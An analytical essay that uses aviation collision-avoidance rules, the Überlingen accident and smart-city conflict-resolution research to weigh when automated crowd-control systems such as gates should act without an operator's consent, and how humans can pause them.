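Aviation's written rules require pilots to follow an airliner's collision-avoidance system when it contradicts the air traffic controller. If the system orders a climb while the controller orders a descent, the pilots must climb. The system, called TCAS (ACAS in the official rules), picks up signals from nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long it will be until they are closest. At cruising height, about 35 seconds before that point, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots then fly the manoeuvre by hand.

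TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, only advises pilots, but they must follow its advice. This rule was less clear in 2002, when one crew over southern Germany followed TCAS and another followed the air traffic controller.

### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official duty on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the order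 to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing was also descending because its pilots were obeying TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller didn't know about either advisory. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but he missed the message, partly because they both spoke at once. A rule that gave the controller priority over TCAS would have helped only if the Boeing's pilots had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, and he never spoke to them about the conflict.

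The written rules contradicted each other. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions but prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. Training guidance from 1997, which ICAO (2002) quoted in a letter to governments after the accident, told pilots to follow the advisory in a conflict. A commentator in FlightGlobal still read ICAO's main documents as giving precedence to the controller.

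In January 2001, two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory and one crew flew the opposite way to the advisory. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the review of the rules followed the report on that incident, while the Überlingen investigation was still under way. ICAO asked governments for urgent action in August 2002 and strengthened its procedures the next year.

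UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the version now in force in Britain, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once they report the advisory, the controller must not try to change their path until they report "clear of conflict". During that time, the controller is not responsible for separating them from the aircraft that their manoeuvre affects. The rule does not specify who reviews the decision afterwards, although the manual of the Boeing's operator required a written report to the authorities after every advisory.

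A resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller for less than a minute. Before it is issued, pilots must obey the controller. *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises crews who ignored the controller's instructions because of only a traffic warning or something they had seen on the TCAS display.

### How well the rule works

EUROCONTROL (2007), Europe's air navigation organisation, describes a later conflict in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb and TCAS told it to descend. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount reports a similar case in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb just before TCAS told it to descend. The other crew followed TCAS, but the 767's crew apparently followed the controller, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. Two incidents with different starting positions are weak evidence. *TCAS RA not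 followed*, a EUROCONTROL presentation by Blajev and Drozdowski, estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

Many crews don't follow advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings to check how crews in core European airspace had responded. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a summary covering nine million flight hours, they report that crews followed only 38 per cent of advisories, and in 58 per cent of cases didn't follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal notes EUROCONTROL's caveat that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether this made flying less safe.

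These are trained professionals with one simple order to follow and their own lives at stake. A city that told its operators to close an entrance whenever an alert showed density above a set level should expect some of them to hesitate too. Airbus has responded with a function, linked to the autopilot and flight director, that helps crews fly the manoeuvre. The equivalent for crowds would be a motorised gate, which brings back the danger of a machine acting on a false reading.

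### When the machine is wrong

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Wen, software called MCAS pushed both planes into a dive. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so it could not check a false reading against a second one.

At Überlingen, people overrode a machine that was right, whereas on the 737 Max they were right but could not overcome the machine in time. Neither a general rule that humans prevail nor one that machines prevail would have suited both cases, so precedence has to depend on the particular task and equipment.

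Mistakes by the two systems also had different consequences. A needless TCAS advisory usually means a brief climb or descent, which the pilots can refuse if it looks dangerous. A needless MCAS command pushed the nose down shortly after take-off, when the aircraft was still low, and the pilots had to work out what was happening before they could undo it.

Wen argues that AI should not yet take priority over people because it cannot make value judgements, but leaves open what should happen if it becomes far more accurate than they are. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, hardly needs to make value judgements, since nobody aboard either aircraft wants a collision. But closing a gate does involve a value judgement if it cuts a protest in two or separates parents from children.

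### How much of this carries over to a gate?

Giving the machine precedence is defensible in TCAS because the task is narrow, the sensors are tested, the advice to both aircraft is coordinated and the manoeuvre is known to be safe. An automatic gate's task could also be narrow if it only stopped entry to one enclosure at a set density. But the danger is harder to define. Software can calculate when two aircraft on a collision course will meet, whereas density is only one sign of a coming crush, and at Mina erratic movement was a better one.

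Aircraft report their altitude in steps of 25 feet, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. People in a crowd carry nothing comparable, and the head-counting that Mint describes is least reliable at the densities where an automatic gate would have to act. Counting people as they enter and leave avoids this problem, but the errors accumulate. If 300 people enter each minute and the counter misses 2 per cent of them, the count will be 360 people short after an hour. In an enclosure of 500 square metres, that is an error of about 0.7 people per square metre.

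Whether a system should act without consent also depends on the quality of the human's information. FlightGlobal explains that pilots should trust TCAS over the controller because it updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar. BFU concedes that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argues that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A steward beside a gate often has better information than a camera above it can provide. This is a reason to let the steward stop the gate even where the operator upstairs cannot.

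Automated crowd control mostly lacks the coordination that TCAS provides between aircraft, where one is instructed to climb and the other to descend. When one entrance closes, people walk to the next, which may belong to another organisation with its own software. The two systems could send the same people back and forth, or both close their entrances and trap people in the street between. An automatic gate would need to exchange decisions with every neighbouring entrance, and with the station if trains are still bringing people in.

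TCAS withholds some orders because the manoeuvre itself may be unsafe. According to the Tupolev's manual, below 1,450 feet it does not order a faster descent, and close to the ground it does not order any climb or descent. An automatic gate would need a similar restriction, such as not closing when the queue outside is already dense. Staff or sensors must also check that nobody is in the way before the gate closes.

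There is less reason to let a system make announcements without consent than to let it operate a gate, because nobody can take back an announcement once people have started to run. According to Hindustan Times' *Raincoats, no selfies*, police suspect that a false announcement caused panic at Chorbagan, where volunteers also blew whistles. Software could broadcast a similar warning in response to a false reading.

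### Seventy seconds for an answer

TCAS needs precedence partly because pilots have no time to discuss its orders. The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) gives 15 to 35 seconds between a resolution advisory and the closest approach. A crowd usually builds up over minutes, but things other than deciding take up much of that time.

Suppose a fenced site of 500 square metres holds 1,500 people, or 3 per square metre. Each minute 300 people enter and 100 leave. The time until density reaches 5 per square metre is:

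t = A × (d₂ − d₁) / (a − b) = 500 × (5 − 3) / (300 − 100) = 5 minutes

A is the area, d₁ and d₂ are the current and critical densities, and a and b are the numbers of people arriving and leaving each minute. Both densities are averages, so if the densest patch is twice as dense as the average, as at Mina, part of the site is already at a density of 6 when the five minutes begin.

If the software raises an alert at 4 people per square metre, half the time has gone and 150 seconds remain. If the software needs 20 seconds to confirm the reading and staff need 60 seconds to close the gate safely, a human has 70 seconds to decide. An operator who is watching the right screen and has authority to close the gate can probably decide in that time. An operator who has to telephone a commander, explain the situation and wait for a decision may not be able to.

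The estimate assumes that people keep leaving. In Kolkata, visitors stayed inside to avoid the rain while others came in through both the entrance and the exit, according to Outlook India's *Raincoats, Ambulances & No VIP Queues*. If nobody leaves the imaginary site, density rises from 4 to 5 in 100 seconds, and only 20 of those seconds are left for the answer.

A system can act with consent, act unless vetoed, or ask for a decision and act only if nobody replies. The third rule is similar to the veto rule but differs when the operator is busy.

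| Operator's response | Act with consent | Act unless vetoed | Act after no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close it" | Gate closes | Gate closes | Gate closes |
| "Keep it open" | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |
| "I'm checking" | Stays open | Closes when the countdown ends | Stays open; operator now decides |
| Nothing | Stays open | Closes when the countdown ends | Closes at the deadline |

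The system would shut the gate at a density of about 4.7 if operators had 30 seconds to veto the closure, and at about 4.9 if they had 60 seconds to give any reply. Under the consent rule, density would rise to about 5.3 if an operator took two minutes to agree.

A system that acts when the operator doesn't reply leaves the decision to an attentive operator while still protecting the crowd if the operator is distracted. This can fail when an operator replies "I'm checking" and then gets a call about something else. That reply should therefore extend the wait by a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the system asks again or closes the gate.

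A venue can also gain time without letting the system act alone. Alerting at 3.5 people per square metre instead of 4 would give the operator 145 seconds to answer instead of 70. A motor that shut the gate in 15 seconds at the press of a key would add another 45 seconds. The earlier alert would cause more false alerts, and the motor would need safety checks, but a person would still make every decision. Venues should try both before removing the need for the operator's consent, because the shortage of time that justifies machine precedence in aviation depends partly on design at a venue.

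### When is a needless closure worth the risk?

Some sites will still have too little time or too few staff. Whether a system should act there depends on how often its alerts are real, how reliably people respond and what a mistake costs. A simple rule puts these together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a tested standard. The system should act without waiting if:

p(1 − q)L > (1 − p)C

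Here p is the chance that the danger is real, q is the chance of a timely and correct human answer, L is the loss if nobody acts on a real danger, and C is the harm from a needless closure. The left side is the expected loss from waiting, because waiting causes a loss only if the danger is real and no timely, correct answer comes. The right side is the expected harm from closing the gate needlessly.

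If p = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 5, the right side is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. When q is 0.6, the left side is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12, so the system should act. When q is 0.95, the left side is 1.5, so it should wait. The two sides are equal when q is about 0.88. On these figures, the system should act even if the operator responds correctly four times out of five.

The answer changes if most alerts are false. At the imaginary festival with 518 alerts, only 3.7 per cent were real. With the same L and C, the expected loss from waiting would be 3.7 even if nobody ever answered, while the expected loss from needless closures would be 4.8, so the system should never act alone. But if a crush counts as 1,000 times worse than a needless closure instead of 20 times, the system should act unless q is above about 0.97. Whoever sets L and C largely decides the outcome by choosing how much disruption to accept for safety.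 A city should make that choice openly and not leave it to the vendor's default settings.

It is also hard to estimate q. Operators answer quickly in a drill, when they expect an alert, and more slowly at the busiest moment of a festival. They may also slow down if they know the gate will close anyway. A correct answer counts only if somebody can carry it out. If there were too few police to act on the alerts at the Maha Kumbh, as an official told Context, q was low there no matter how alert the control room was. The formula would then favor automatic action, but on open ground without gates the system may have nothing to close.

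The rule's most serious fault is that it treats a closure as harmless except for its cost C. The 300 people a minute who can no longer enter have to wait outside. If the forecourt measures 300 square metres and already holds 600 people, its density will rise from 2 to 5 people per square metre in three minutes. The reading inside would improve while the danger grew outside, the reverse of what happened at Hillsborough.

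Suppose closing the gate has a one-in-five chance of causing an equally bad crush outside, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the system waits, the gate closes only when the danger is real and the operator answers in time, with probability pq = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Acting without waiting therefore adds 0.82 × 20 = 16.4 to the right side, which rises from 3.5 to 19.9. The left side is still 12, so the system should now wait, even though the density inside and the operator's reliability haven't changed. A gate that acts alone must measure crowding both inside and outside, and the venue needs to know beforehand where the people it turns away will go.

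### Automatic cut-offs after Kolkata

The crush in Kolkata led Garhwal Post, a newspaper in northern India, to demand "automated capacity cut-offs" before the coming Kumbh Mela at Haridwar. Its editorial criticised organisers for relying on fixed calculations instead of live measurements, and asked for wide exit routes and accountability. It did not specify what a cut-off would close, at what density, or whether an official could overrule it.

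The measures that the authorities and organisers announced rely on people. The organisers' association asked for raincoats and walkie-talkies at each pandal, and police officers were to keep entrances and exits clear and monitor announcements, Hindustan Times reported. The chief minister said crowds would be restricted "if needed", which leaves somebody to judge when that is. At one pandal in Delhi, the head of security told The Tribune that his staff don't stop entry at all and only direct people and keep the way clear (*After Kolkata stampede, Delhi pandals step up crowd safety measures*).

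None of these accounts describes an automatic cut-off in use. The nearest case is the loudspeaker warning in Seoul's 2023 drill, though it is unclear whether software started it. The warning was also a weaker measure than a closed gate, because people could ignore it.

At Chorbagan, a cut-off on the main entrance would not have stopped the people who were coming in through the exit. It might still have helped before the rain began, but its limit would have depended on somebody's estimate of the space. Monika Vij, a geographer quoted in Hindustan Times' *A fine balance*, says that planners often get the width of a lane wrong because they don't subtract the parked vehicles, stalls and pandal structures. If a cut-off admits 2,500 people to a nominal 500 square metres, density should peak at 5 people per square metre. If stalls take up 100 of those square metres, density can reach 6.25 even when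 the system works as designed.

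## Can software resolve conflicting commands before they are carried out?

An automatic gate would share its street with other automatic devices. Nearby traffic lights might be sending cars past the venue while an ambulance service's software is trying to clear the road outside the entrance. Even if each program did its own job correctly, the crowd could end up less safe. *Detection of Runtime Conflicts* (2016), an early study of such clashes, used data from a real city and a list of 41 future services. It concluded that cities can resolve many of the conflicts only while the services are running.

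Meiyi Ma and John Stankovic, computer scientists who began this work at the University of Virginia, have worked with several colleagues to develop software that checks commands before any device carries them out. CityGuard detects conflicts, CityResolver tries to resolve them, and SaSTL is a language for writing the rules that commands must follow. All three deal mainly with conflicts between the actions of machines, and a person makes the final decision. It is less clear whether the method could also handle an operator's order.

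### From a request to a decision

*CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) describes a watchdog program that sits between a city's services and the devices they control. Each service is a program with one job, such as easing traffic or clearing a route for ambulances. When a service sends a request, it specifies the device, the action, how long the action should last and anything that must happen first. The watchdog intercepts the request and checks for two kinds of conflict. A device conflict occurs when services give one device incompatible commands. An environmental conflict occurs when the effects of one or more commands break a safety rule, even if no two commands concern the same device.

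| Conflict | Example from CityGuard | Possible equivalent for crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Device, opposite commands | One service turns a signal green and another turns it red | One program opens a gate and another shuts it |
| Device, different durations | Ambulances need green for 10 minutes; the traffic service wants red every 2 minutes | A station wants a gate shut for 10 minutes, a stadium for 2 |
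| Environmental, opposite effects | One service evacuates an area while another directs vehicles into it | One program empties a square while signs elsewhere send people there |
| Environmental, added effects | Two noise sources are each within the limit but exceed it together | Two venues empty at once into a station that could cope with either |

The conflicts in the last two rows matter most for crowds, because no single device receives contradictory commands and a simple interlock on the gate would not detect them. The software has to predict what the commands will do to find these conflicts.

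CityGuard mostly resolved conflicts by accepting the command with the highest priority. The next year, Ma, Stankovic and Feng, in *CityResolver*, replaced this with a search for better combinations. With the monitor described in *Runtime Monitoring of Safety and Performance Requirements in Smart Cities* (2019), the full process has six steps:

1. A service requests an action.
2. A simulator predicts how the city will change over a set period if the device carries out the request.
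3. A monitor checks the prediction against the city's written requirements.
4. If the prediction meets them all, the command goes through. If it violates one, the software treats this as a conflict.
5. CityResolver draws up a few alternatives, such as rejecting or delaying some of the requests, and simulates each one.
6. A city manager compares the alternatives on a dashboard and chooses one, unless a rule set in advance makes the choice.

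The fifth step needs a shortcut. Eleven requests that the software can each accept or reject give 2,048 combinations, too many to simulate while an ambulance waits. CityResolver therefore gives every request i a priority weight wᵢ and a value μᵢ, which is 1 if the request is accepted and 0 if not. It then looks for the combination that makes

Σ wᵢμᵢ

as large as possible, provided that μᵢ + μⱼ ≤ 1 for any two requests that contradict each other.

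In an example from Ma and colleagues, a traffic service requests that seven lights on First Avenue in Manhattan stay green, while an emergency service requests three green lights on East 4th Street, which crosses it. Each traffic request has a weight of 1 and each emergency request a weight of 2. The highest-scoring combination drops the request for the avenue's light at the crossing and grants the rest, for a score of 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12. Granting that request would mean dropping two linked emergency requests, for a score of 7 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 9.

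Because the weights add up, several low-priority requests can outweigh a high-priority one. For example, an emergency request worth 2 would lose to three traffic requests worth 1 each if it contradicted all three. A city that wanted ambulances always to come first would need a much larger weight for emergency requests or a separate rule.

### A street that two services want

The following case uses invented numbers. A concert is ending, and 1,200 people are standing on 400 square metres of pavement, a density of 3 people per square metre. Each minute, 100 more people arrive than leave. The event service asks to close the adjoining street to vehicles for 15 minutes, which would give the crowd another 800 square metres. The emergency service needs the street open because an ambulance will pass in three minutes. The city requires that density stay below 4 people per square metre and that no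 ambulance be delayed by more than 60 seconds.

| Option | Peak density (people per square metre) | Ambulance delay | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street now and send the ambulance round | 3 | 120 seconds | Ambulance delay |
| Keep it open for all 15 minutes | 6.75 | None | Density |
| Close it as soon as the ambulance has passed | 3.75 | None | None |

The manager would probably choose to close the street as soon as the ambulance has passed, because this is the only option without a violation. Neither service had asked for this, and a rule that favoured ambulances might have left the street open for the full 15 minutes.

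But the choice depends on the forecast. If more than 133 extra people arrive each minute, rather than the forecast 100, density will reach 4 before the ambulance has passed. If the ambulance is two minutes late, density will peak at 4.25. Every option would then involve a violation, and the manager would have to choose between a minute of excessive crowding and an ambulance that arrives two minutes later.

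The dashboard would show the manager how badly each option breaks each requirement. CityResolver measures this in three ways: the largest excess over the limit, the share of time above it, and the excess added up over time. These measures can rank options differently. If the limit is 4, a plan that lets density reach 7 for one minute is worse on the first measure than a plan that holds it at 4.5 for ten minutes, but better on the other two.

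| Measure over ten minutes | 7 for one minute | 4.5 for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest excess | 3 | 0.5 |
| Share of time above the limit | 10% | 100% |
| Excess added up over time | 3 | 5 |

The first plan scores better on two of the three measures, although people at a density of 7 per square metre can no longer control their own movement. Adding up the excess makes sense for air pollution, which harms people through long exposure, but a crowd dashboard should show the largest excess first.

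CityResolver also accepts rules set in advance, such as one that an option must never break the limit on ambulance delays, so that the manager does not have to decide every time. Such a rule establishes which of the city's aims takes precedence when they conflict.

### Writing a rule that a machine can check

The monitor can check only requirements written in a formal language. CityResolver used Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which can state that a measured value must "always" stay below a limit during some period or "eventually" fall below it. STL has no convenient way to describe places. *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (Ma, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced Spatial Aggregation Signal Temporal Logic (SaSTL), which adds operators that take the average, total, highest or lowest value over an area, or count the places that meet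 a condition. Of 1,000 requirements collected from more than 70 cities, STL could express 184 and SaSTL 950.

With words in place of the usual symbols, a crowd requirement might look like this:

Everywhere(station entrances) Always(next 10 minutes) [Highest(within 50 metres) density < 4]

For every place labelled as a station entrance, the monitor checks that the highest density reading within 50 metres stays below 4 people per square metre throughout the next ten minutes.

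The rule needs to use the highest reading. If five cameras near an entrance read 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so a rule based on the average would not detect the crowding at the fifth camera. SaSTL can also express a rule that 90 per cent of entrances must be safe, but that rule would be satisfied even with a crush at one entrance in ten.

SaSTL also has a default that could be dangerous for crowds. As Ma and colleagues define it, a place with no reading counts as meeting the requirement. If every camera near an entrance failed, the monitor would report no violation there. In Puri, where fewer than half of the approved cameras ever worked, many places could have passed such a check only because they had no readings. A city could guard against this by also requiring each camera to have sent a new picture in the last minute.

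Translation from English causes errors too. One requirement in the New York simulation is that during an event, no more than 50 pedestrians should wait at an intersection for more than 10 minutes. But its formula requires the number to stay below 50 at every moment of the ten minutes. Under the formula, 60 people waiting for 30 seconds would be a violation, though the English sentence allows it. Using "eventually" instead of "always" in the formula would have been closer to the English. Neither version measures density, since 50 people might fill a small traffic island or barely occupy a wide pavement. City staff write CityGuard's requirements in English, and someone translates them by hand. In that translation, the rule against vehicle collisions became "fewer than zero collisions", which is impossible.

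*An Intelligent Assistant for Converting City Requirements to Formal Specification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CitySpec, a tool that helps translate written city requirements into formal specifications. Many of the requirements in the paper's collection were too vague for a machine: 27.6 per cent lacked a location, 29.1 per cent lacked a proper quantifier, and 90 per cent gave no time or only a default such as "always". CitySpec picks out these elements, asks the user for any that are missing and requests confirmation. An official who typed "the entrance must not get too crowded" would have to supply a number.

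CitySpec may be worse at catching a mistake like the one about waiting pedestrians, because the user confirms key words, such as "intersection", "50" and "10 minutes", and these were all right. Chen and colleagues simplify the formula on the screen because most policymakers can't read formal logic. A safer check would be to show the official made-up situations and ask which should count as violations.

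### What the New York simulation compared

Ma and colleagues ran the main test of the combined system in a computer model of New York, using the traffic simulator SUMO and real data on how many vehicles enter key streets. They added ten services, including traffic, emergency, pedestrian and event services, and took readings from about 10,000 simulated points. They ran the model for 30 simulated days without a monitor, and again with the SaSTL monitor and conflict resolution.

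| Measure | No monitor | With monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality index (lower is better) | 67.91 | 40.18 | 40.8% |
| Noise (decibels) | 73.32 | 41.42 | 43.5% |
| Emergency vehicle waiting time (seconds) | 20.32 | 11.88 | 41.5% |
| Pedestrian waiting time (seconds) | 190.2 | 61.1 | 67.9% |
| Vehicle waiting time (seconds) | 112.12 | 59.22 | 47.2% |

The paper's text gives 40.8 per cent for air quality and 47.2 per cent for pedestrian waiting time. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because 47.2 per cent is the reduction for vehicles. The pedestrian figures in the same table work out to a reduction of 67.9 per cent.

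These gains are large, but the baseline was a city in which ten automated services acted with nobody checking for conflicts, and no city has to run its services that way. The simulation therefore shows that coordinating the ten services works better than leaving them uncoordinated. It did not include an ordinary city, or a control room where people settle the conflicts, for comparison. CityGuard's simulation illustrates the problem with such a baseline, because the services themselves would have caused the vehicle collisions that its watchdog prevented, which numbered up to 20 in an hour.

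Some of the figures are also hard to believe. A drop of 32 decibels cuts sound to less than a thousandth of its original intensity, which changes to traffic signals and routes could hardly achieve on a real street. The emergency vehicles still waited longer on average than the 10 seconds that CityGuard and CityResolver use as an example limit. In the CityGuard paper, emergency vehicles save "up to 101%" of their waiting time, which is impossible if the saving is a share of the original wait.

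The greatest limitation for crowd safety is that the results include pedestrian waiting times but not crowd densities. Shorter waits at crossings could make a crush more likely if people reach a full station entrance sooner.

Ma and colleagues also ran the monitor on real measurements from Chicago and from Aarhus in Denmark. The Aarhus data are more relevant to crowds because all five requirements concerned traffic around public events. Between 11 am and 2 pm, the city met each requirement on fewer than half of the 60 days. But these were recordings from 2014, so nobody could act on the results. The results show that the monitor can process real data, but not whether its interventions help. The software did not control a real street in any of the tests of CityGuard, CityResolver or SaSTL.

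Speed may be less of an obstacle. Checking all five New York requirements one after another took 2,678 seconds with the standard method and 101 seconds with the improved one. Checking the requirement about waiting pedestrians took less than 5 seconds. In the earlier example of an automatic gate, the operator had 70 seconds to answer, which would be long enough to check one crowd rule. The software would also need time to simulate the alternatives.

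### Simpler ways to settle a conflict

Many systems resolve conflicting commands without prediction. Chaki and Bouguettaya's *Adaptive Priority-based Conflict Resolution of IoT Services* (2021) describes the usual strategies for smart homes, where two residents may want different room temperatures. The software can average the requests, follow the first one, or use a fixed order of priority. The paper's own method changes the priorities with the circumstances. If a resident with a cold wants 25°C and a healthy one wants 19°C, it weights their requests 0.72 and 0.28, which gives about 23°C.

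Software can average conflicting requests to a thermostat, but usually not to a gate, which is normally either open or shut. Obeying the first request would be a poor rule for crowds, because the request to keep an entrance open normally comes before anyone sees a danger. Ranking the requesters in a fixed order is quick and easy to explain afterwards, which matters in an inquiry. But the result depends only on who is asking, so an ambulance request would keep a street open even if another road were just as fast.

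Priorities also require somebody who can impose them on everyone. In *DeResolver*, a later system, Yuan, Ma and colleagues have city services negotiate with one another instead, arguing that the services' inconsistent and private objectives make central control difficult. This might suit a stadium and a railway that will not accept each other's authority, but each would still have to decide beforehand what its software may concede. A more recent Rutgers University project, *SCC-IRG Track 1*, addresses the wider problem of "socially informed" governance of conflicts between services, including ways to prevent them.

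### An operator's order as one more request

None of these methods was designed to check a human order. In CityResolver, the services make the requests, and a person chooses between options or writes the rules for choosing. But a control room could, in principle, run an operator's order through the same check. If an operator ordered a gate shut, the software would simulate the closure and look for violations before the gate moved.

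Software that checks commands before they are carried out could prevent some serious mistakes, such as shutting a gate when the forecourt outside is already filling up. At Hillsborough, where police opened gates to relieve a crush outside, it might have predicted that the terraces would overfill. It could then have proposed opening the gates while steering people to another part of the ground, if there was room.

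The check would be only as good as the requirements, though. CityGuard leaves these to "city personnel", who may not include the police commander, the railway or the stewards. If the city had a limit on queues outside a station but none on crowding inside, the software would flag closing the entrance but never leaving it open. It also wouldn't flag an order that cut a protest in two unless somebody had written a formula for that concern. An order that violates a requirement may still be right, as when a commander accepts a long traffic jam to empty a dangerous square.

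Prediction is also difficult. CityResolver's simulator accounts for foreseeable disturbances, such as rush hour or a scheduled event. For accidents and other surprises, it relies on new readings and further requests after the city has changed. That may work for a traffic jam that builds over half an hour, but at Chorbagan, a downpour and a false announcement changed where people were trying to go within minutes.

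The simulation's forecast also depends on which estimate of current crowd density it starts from. In the earlier stadium example, the camera reads 3.5 people per square metre and the steward estimates 5.5. If the software starts from the camera's figure, it may predict that the open gate is safe and treat the steward's request to close it as a needless disruption. The forecast would then repeat any error in the camera's figure in a more persuasive form. The control room should run the simulation from both figures. If only one run shows that the gate needs to close, staff need a better measurement more than a forecast.

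Falco (2020), in *Death by AI*, cites a more general doubt from the software-safety expert Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents arise from interactions between parts that have not failed, and that testing, simulation and standard formal verification cannot establish whether a system is safe. In response, Falco proposes that the network connecting a city's machines should itself detect conflicting commands. This would catch two programs sending opposite commands to a gate, but not a prediction that misjudges the crowd. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CityGuard improves safety but does not guarantee it.

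When the software predicts that an order will cause harm, it could show a warning while the device obeys, ask the operator to confirm, or refuse the order. A warning leaves the final decision with the operator but adds one more alert that they may ignore. Asking for confirmation takes time and may lead the operator to abandon a correct order. Refusal lets the software overrule the operator, and the case for allowing this is much weaker than for a collision-avoidance system, since nobody has shown that these forecasts are accurate for dense crowds.

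If the software rejects an order to shut a gate, the gate stays open and people keep walking in. The software should therefore simulate what happens if nobody acts and compare that with the simulated result of the order. For now, it seems more sensible to carry out the operator's order at once and run the check at the same time, so that the operator can reverse the order if the forecast shows a danger elsewhere. Opening a gate into a crowded enclosure is an exception because nobody can quickly undo it, so it may be worth taking a few seconds to confirm the order first.

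Many human orders would never reach the software. A commander who radios stewards to hold back a queue sends no command to a device, so a watchdog placed between services and devices cannot intercept the order. Even a typed order may be incomplete. "Shut the gate" doesn't specify for how long, and CityGuard records a missing duration as zero. Its designers expect the later check on environmental effects to catch any resulting problem.

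The method is more promising where two organisations can both operate the same gate. If a stadium manager orders it open and a police commander orders it shut, the software can hold both commands, show each person the other's order, and look for an alternative, such as admitting people at half the usual rate. If no alternative meets the requirements, the software needs a rule for which order takes precedence. In CityResolver, precedence would depend partly on the weights. A city would have to decide whether the commander's order outweighs the manager's, and whether several automated requests together could outweigh either.

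## Who may pause the system, and what runs in its place?

A city that can't rank every possible order in advance could instead decide who may switch the software off, for how long, and what replaces it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes such rules for electricity grids, heating in public buildings and traffic lights. Under these rules, every pause leads to a fallback state, a mode of operation that engineers have already tested. The paper does not discuss crowds, but it covers time limits and fallbacks, which the laws on human oversight mostly don't specify.

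### Three powers to pause

| Level | Who may pause | When | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the integrity of the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

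Engineers may use the operator stop before they have full evidence if immediate harm is plausible. Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can grant the two longer pauses. Every override must produce a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report afterwards. A board hold also requires a plan to reduce the harm.

The evidence comes from four monitors, which are measurements that the system updates as it runs. One is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a particular group with the harm to everyone else:

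D = (h₁ / b₁) / (h₂ / b₂)

Here h is the harm and b is a baseline such as demand, with 1 for the group and 2 for everyone else. Suppose a station closes the entrance that has the lift. If 30 of 200 passengers who need step-free access can't get in, and neither can 100 of the 2,000 other passengers, D is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. The default threshold is 1.2, so this closure would trigger an override.

The other monitors are a predicted hazard rate (threshold 0.0001 per hour), the minutes of lost accessibility in 24 hours (threshold 30) and a service-quality index, whose threshold depends on the service. Mushkani offers these numbers as illustrations for each city to replace. The hazard threshold would be hard to apply to crowds because it amounts to one hazardous event in 10,000 hours. At a stadium open for 100 hours a year, it would take about a century to check the predictions.

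An algorithm connects the monitors to the fallbacks:

1. The system chooses its next action and updates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its threshold, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor crosses its threshold, a table set in advance determines the level of the response.
4. The system logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to the fallback for that level.
5. A timer starts, and a review begins.

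The algorithm switches to the fallback as soon as a reading crosses the threshold, without any human decision, but the policy that accompanies it says the two longer pauses need a decision by the official or the board. A city would have to choose between the two versions. If it followed the algorithm, one piece of software would override another, and a faulty sensor could pause a system that was working well.

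Much of the proposal concerns preparation and review. Before launch, staff run the software in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions but controls nothing, and rehearse the escalation rules with community organisations. After an incident, they fill in a form with the trigger, the level, the fallback, its duration, the people affected and the causes. Such a form would have helped investigators in Prayagraj and Kolkata, but it has no entry for a request that an official refused or an alert that an operator dismissed.

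### What the simulations compared

Mushkani tested the proposal in three simulations. In the first, an electricity grid runs short and has to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day. The ordinary controller cuts customers with medical or accessibility needs at 5.61 times the rate of the others. The fallback cuts the same total and lowers the ratio to 0.69. The other customers' losses rise from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours, and they are now cut at about 1.45 times the rate of customers with medical or accessibility needs (1 / 0.69). That would exceed the limit of 1.2 if the limit protected them too.

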